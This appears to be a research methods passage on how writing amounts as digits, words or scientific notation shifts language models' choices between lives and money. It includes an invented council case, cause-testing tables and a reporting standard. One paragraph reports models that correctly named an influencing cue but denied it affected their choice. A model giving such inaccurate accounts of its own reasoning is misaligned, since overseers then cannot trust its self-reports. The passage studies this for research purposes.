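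A model could supply the missing rule itself. Governments publish official values for preventing a death, and a model that recalls one and compares it with 4.2 million dollars would be following a rule as firm as any average. Its choices should then be the same in every notation it can read. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a similar but cruder rule in the hotel study. When the user was a student travelling on a tight budget, it picked the cheaper room every time and ignored everything else. Writing the numbers as words would be unlikely to change the choices of a model with a rule like that, but the rule would also lead to poor choices of hotel room.

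Large notation shifts seem unlikely in simple gambles with the steadiest recent models. For choices between lives and money, the evidence is too indirect to support a confident prediction, and at least one leading model, Opus 5, is still sensitive to wording. The dollar gambles would be an easy place to start testing. At the highest stakes, the sure amounts run from 5 million to 15 million dollars in steps of 250,000, and all 41 have an exact and fairly natural mixed form, such as "5.25 million dollars". Running each amount 50 times would take 2,050 choices per notation for each model. If a model showed no shift there but did show one in the health dilemma, that would be the first real support for the argument that calculation protects a model from notation effects, but only in choices where it calculates.

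## Finding the cause of a shift and deciding what to report

If one of these experiments produces a shift, the fitted curves show how far the rate moved but usually not why. To find the cause, a researcher changes one suspected cause at a time and checks whether the shift changes with it.

### Rival causes and what each predicts

The middle column of the table contains predictions. The last column shows how far researchers have tested them.

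| Cause | What should happen if it explains the shift | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Two runs of an identical prompt differ as much as two notations do | Measured on life-saving choices |
| Misreading | The model fails comprehension checks in one notation, and the shift shrinks once the prompt restates the amount | Arithmetic and number comparison only |
| Tokens | The shift follows digit grouping and recurs when the same characters are split differently | Arithmetic and question answering only |
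| Implied meaning | Adding "exactly" or "about" changes the shift | Models' interpretations and impressions of speakers, not choices that depend on the amount |
| Type of text | Choices change when scientific notation appears elsewhere in the prompt, even if the amounts stay in digits | No direct test |

Restating the amount in a second notation should shrink the shift whatever its cause, because a prompt with both "one million dollars" and "1000000 dollars" gives the model both sets of tokens and both implied meanings. A smaller shift is therefore evidence of misreading only if the model also failed the comprehension checks.

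A researcher who can't control how a model splits text can compare models whose tokenizers group digits differently. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* reports similar patterns in Qwen3 and Olmo3, which split digits differently, and concludes that tokenization was unlikely to drive its main findings. A notation shift of the same size in both families would also be evidence against digit grouping as the cause, but not against every token effect, because number words replace the digit tokens in both.

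Asking the model whether the notation influenced it is unlikely to help. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two groups of people to save, and added short cues such as a survey result favouring one group. Some cues backfired and pushed the model towards the other group. In 78 per cent of the significant backfires across two benchmarks, the model correctly identified the cue when asked afterwards but denied that it had affected the choice. Models are presumably even less able to report the influence of a few missing commas.

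The same study provides a measure of noise. The researchers ran every prompt without a cue a second time, and the share choosing each group changed by an average of 1.1 percentage points on the life-saving choices. The average ranged from 0.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 1.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. In a study of similar size, a one-point difference between notations would therefore need no further explanation. (The repeats covered only models answering without reasoning, so a study that allows reasoning needs its own.)

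### Evidence on the type of text

Some indirect evidence supports the idea that scientific notation makes a model answer like a technical report. Blandfort and colleagues added nonsense to their life-saving choices, including the false sum "2 * 3 + 4/2 = 111". When the choice was between rich and poor people, the sum reduced GPT-5.2's preference for saving the poor by about 11 per cent. The model also chose the larger group about 93 per cent of the time, up from about 80. The text-type explanation predicts this, since the arithmetic seems to have made the model choose more by the number of people saved.

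Other results from the same experiment weaken this reading. A string of random characters also lowered GPT-5.2's preference for the poor, by 5.4 per cent, and the sum had no significant effect on its choices by age or gender. Both gibberish and the sum shifted Llama 3.3 70B's choices, but neither shifted DeepSeek V3.2's. Across the three models, 11 of 54 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about three. Nonsense therefore seems to affect some choices, but the evidence for a special effect of mathematics comes from one model and one kind of choice. The sum was also wrong, so the mistake itself may have contributed to the effect.

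In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) found a much larger change when he replaced whole stories with symbols. In one story, a coach picks between three plans with the same average benefit. Five models together chose the riskiest plan in 85.6 per cent of decisions when the team was losing and 0.8 per cent when the game was tied. Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, abstract versions in mathematical notation. Both gave indifference as their answer every time, whether the problem concerned gains or losses.

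o3's answers show that the symbolic problem defined value as a linear function of the payoff, so only the average mattered and indifference was the correct answer. The symbols also removed the whole story instead of changing how its numbers looked. The result therefore doesn't show that mathematical notation makes a model impartial. Not all of the original difference was a bias either, because a team that is 15 points behind with two minutes left has sensible reasons to gamble that a team in a tied game lacks.

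Format can also change answers to questions with no right answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary chat with JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. With JSON, one model went from never naming cerulean as its colour to always naming it, and its rate of answering "carpenter" for an occupation rose from 0 to 90 per cent. Answers became more generic in 31 of the 44 models. These results may not apply to number notation, because choosing a favourite colour is very different from making a decision about lives, and asking for JSON dictates the form of the reply, while writing a cost in scientific notation does not. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) is closer in subject and reports several cases in which irrelevant context changed moral judgements, but irrelevant context is not the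 same as notation.

A simple, direct test is to keep the dilemma in digits and add a sentence such as "The ministry's archive holds 3 × 10^6 documents" in one version and the same sentence with "3,000,000" in the other. The lives and the money are written the same way in both versions, so if the model's choices differ, the type of text becomes a serious explanation.

### One case from start to finish

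In this invented case, an open model decides whether a council should pay for a safety scheme that will save one life. The researcher writes 30 such dilemmas with costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million dollars, and runs each one 50 times at each cost, giving 7,500 choices per notation. The model's rate is 4.0 million dollars per life when costs are written like "$1000000" and 5.6 million when they are written like "one million dollars". The ratio is 1.40 (95 per cent interval 1.27 to 1.55). The two curves are equally steep (c = 2).

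The researcher first reruns the "$1000000" version unchanged. The rate is 4.1 million instead of 4.0 million, a ratio of about 1.02, so sampling noise can't explain the shift.

The versions also differ in an unintended way, because only one has a dollar sign. Changing "$1000000" to "1000000 dollars" raises the digits rate to 4.2 million and lowers the ratio to 1.33.

The researcher next checks comprehension by asking the model, right after each choice, to restate the cost in the other notation. The model always gets the number words right, but in 6 per cent of the runs with digits it adds a zero, reading 4000000 as forty million, and rejects the scheme as far too expensive. Counting only the runs in which the model read the cost correctly raises the digits rate from 4.2 to 4.5 million and gives a ratio of 1.24. The size of this change is plausible, because with c = 2, reading the cost as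 ten times too high in 6 per cent of runs should lower the rate by about 6 per cent.

To test whether tokenization is the cause, the researcher changes the split of 1000000 from the usual 100 / 000 / 0 to 1 / 000 / 000 without changing the characters. The extra zeros disappear, and the digits rate over all runs rises from 4.2 to 4.5 million. This matches the rate in the correctly read runs, so the usual split seems to matter only because it leads the model to misread the cost. As a control, the researcher splits some ordinary words in the prompt in an unusual way. The rate stays at 4.2 million, so the model isn't just reacting to an unusual split.

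The researcher then puts "exactly" before every cost. The rate for number words falls from 5.6 million to 4.9 million, while the rate for digits stays at 4.5 million in the correctly read runs, so the ratio between them is 1.09. With "about" instead, the rate for digits rises to 5.2 million and the rate for words stays at 5.6 million. The model apparently treats a cost in words as approximate and gives it less weight.

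The last candidate is the type of text, since long numbers without commas might make the prompt resemble a spreadsheet. To test this, the researcher adds an unrelated sentence about a library to the version with "exactly" and number words. The rate is 4.8 million if the library has "3000000 books" and 4.9 million if it has "three million books". This difference is within the noise, although one sentence may not be enough to make a prompt resemble a spreadsheet.

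| Prompts compared | Digits (million dollars per life) | Words (million dollars per life) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 4.0 | 5.6 | 1.40 |
| "Dollars" in both | 4.2 | 5.6 | 1.33 |
| Correctly read runs only | 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.24 |
| Correctly read runs, with "exactly" | 4.5 | 4.9 | 1.09 |

On a log scale, the dollar sign accounts for about 15 per cent of the original shift, misreading for 20 per cent and implied meaning for 40 per cent. The other 25 per cent is unexplained. The interval for this unexplained part, expressed as a ratio, runs from 0.99 to 1.20, so there may be no remaining difference or one of up to a fifth.

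### Why causes combine

Each cause in the table could produce a shift alone, but more than one can be present at once. In the council case, the token split causes the misreading, so fixing either removes the same part of the shift. Implied meaning acts separately and affects even the runs in which the model reads every figure correctly.

The share of the shift attributed to each cause can also depend on the order of the tests. Adding "exactly" might make the amount sound precise and also help the model read the digits more accurately. A researcher who added it before checking comprehension would then attribute to implied meaning some of the shift that misreading caused. Running the tests in both orders would reveal this overlap.

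Causes can also partly cancel each other out. If the model had dropped a zero in 6 per cent of the runs with digits instead of adding one, misreading would have raised the digits rate from 4.5 to 4.8 million. The ratio of the words rate to the digits rate would then have been 1.17, and correcting the misreading would have increased it to 1.24. The comprehension check is therefore needed even when the ratio is close to 1.

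### Comparing the remedies

No study seems to have tested any of these remedies on a notation shift, so the table lists what each one should fix and whether researchers have tested it on any kind of choice.

| Remedy | What it should fix | Tested on choices? |
|---|---|---|
| One notation for both options | Trouble comparing amounts across notations | No |
| Amounts restated before the choice | Misreading, and perhaps other causes | No |
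| Worked examples | Misreading | Yes, but with examples that favoured one option |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Misreading and reactions to irrelevant form | Yes, with mixed results |
| Averaging over notations | Dependence of the published figure on one notation | No |

Using one notation for both options takes no extra work and avoids mixed pairs, the only kind that models got wrong in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. The numbers in that study had two to nine digits before conversion, which covers the council's millions but not 4.2 billion dollars. Even with a single notation, the published rate still depends on which one the researcher picks.

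Evidence from arithmetic tasks supports restating the amount, as in "4000000 dollars (four million dollars)". Reddy and colleagues found that adding a list of equivalent digits to a prompt already in the matching language raised the odds of a correct answer by about 40 per cent. Restating the amount is probably the best option for someone who wants advice from a model and doesn't need to measure the effect of notation. A researcher who uses it should swap the order of the two forms in half the runs, because the model may give more weight to whichever comes first.

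Worked examples that teach a model to read a notation can also influence what it chooses. Blandfort and colleagues gave models three examples in which the same group was saved despite being smaller. These examples strongly influenced later choices, and more so when the models reasoned first. They also led to missing answers. Qwen3-235B with reasoning gave no valid answer in 61 per cent of runs after examples favouring the rich, compared with 15 per cent after examples favouring the poor. An example for a notation study should therefore show only a conversion, such as "four million dollars is 4000000 dollars".

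Step-by-step reasoning is the protection with the most evidence from actual choices. Blandfort and colleagues tested one irrelevant sentence saying that a survey had found one group listened to more jazz than the other. Without reasoning, the sentence changed Llama 3.3 70B's log odds by an average of 2.94, enough to turn an even choice into 95 to 5. With reasoning, the average change was 0.09. The protection is incomplete, though, because the false sum affected both GPT-5.2 and Llama while they were reasoning.

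Payne found no consistent advantage for reasoning models. In the coaching story, the effect of being behind was 1.64 for o3 and 1.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking, compared with 1.84 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. This seems to conflict with *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, which credits calculation for the stability of newer models. The tasks may explain the difference. Payne gave every option the same average payoff, so the models could not find a best option by calculation, whereas they could in most of the play-money choices. The council's decision is more like Payne's task because calculation can't settle it.

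Averaging over notations gives a steadier number, but it may not describe the model's behaviour. The geometric mean of the council rates for "1000000 dollars" and "one million dollars" is 4.85 million dollars per life. At that cost, the model funds the scheme in 43 per cent of runs with digits and 57 per cent with words. If its curves were ten times steeper, the figures would be 5 and 95 per cent. The average would then suggest that the model has no preference at that cost, even though its answer would depend almost entirely on how the user typed the number.

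The average also depends on which notations the researcher includes. Adding scientific notation with a rate of 3.0 million would lower it from 4.85 to 4.13 million, even though the model hasn't changed. An average makes sense if the weights match how often users write each form, because it then estimates the typical rate for that group of users. The researcher should still report the separate rates beside it.

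### A reporting standard

A published trade-off rate should come with enough detail for somebody else to repeat the measurement and judge how much it depends on notation. The minimum is:

- the exact text of every prompt, including system instructions and the required reply format;
- the model version, the dates of the runs, and the tokenizer and number splits if known;
- the comprehension score for each notation, measured with the same settings as the choices;
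- the rate and its 95 per cent interval for each notation, with the number of refusals and unreadable replies;
- the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, with its interval and the same ratio for repeated identical prompts.

The reply format is on the list because it can matter more than small edits to the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on everyday dilemmas from an internet forum. The models' verdicts were fairly robust to surface changes but depended heavily on whose point of view the story took and on how the prompt asked for a verdict.

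For the council case, the main table could look like this.

| Exact string at a cost of one million | Token split | Costs read correctly | Rate in million dollars per life (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1000000 | $ / 100 / 000 / 0 | 94% | 4.0 (3.4 to 4.6) |
| 1000000 dollars | 100 / 000 / 0 / dollars | 94% | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) |
| one million dollars | one / million / dollars | 100% | 5.6 (4.8 to 6.5) |

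The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is 1.40 (1.27 to 1.55), compared with 1.02 for identical prompts. The interval for this ratio is a better test of whether digits and words differ than the last two intervals in the table, which overlap slightly. Differences between the 30 dilemmas widen those two intervals but cancel out of the ratio.

With many notations, the highest and lowest rates will differ even if notation has no effect. If each of five rates has a random error of about 3 per cent, the highest will typically exceed the lowest by about 7 per cent. A fair test compares the gap across five notations with the gap across five repeats of one identical prompt.

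### When to keep a claim and when to withdraw it

A researcher can ignore a shift if the claim would still hold at the largest value in the shift's interval. The council results show that the model will pay more than one million dollars to save a life, because the rate is well above that in every notation. They don't support a single price of 4.2 million dollars, so the researcher should report a range of 4.0 to 5.6 million dollars and name the notations.

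Suppose instead that the researcher wants to claim that the model values a life at less than a council guideline of 5 million dollars. The claim is true when the numbers are written in digits but false when they are written in words, so the researcher should withdraw it, whether or not they know what caused the shift.

A shift that isn't statistically significant isn't necessarily small. If the ratio is 1.05 with an interval from 0.7 to 1.6, the study has too little data to rule out an increase of more than 50%. The researcher should then collect more data or limit the claim to the notation tested.

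Claims about direction are often safer than claims about size. Blandfort and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that the user would prefer to save the old, and it saved the young more often. They then reworded the sentence in ten ways, including capitals, typos and the passive voice. Across these versions, the model saved the young in 63 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent without the sentence. A notation study could similarly find that a model favours one group in every notation but by different amounts, and the claim that it favours that group would still hold.

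The cause of a shift matters most when a researcher has to replace a withdrawn figure. If misreading explains the whole shift, the researcher can keep only the rate from the notation that the model reads correctly. If implied precision explains it, the researcher can report both rates, one for costs the model treats as exact and one for costs it treats as approximate. If the notations differ only in how they are split into tokens, the researcher has no reason to prefer either rate and should report the range.
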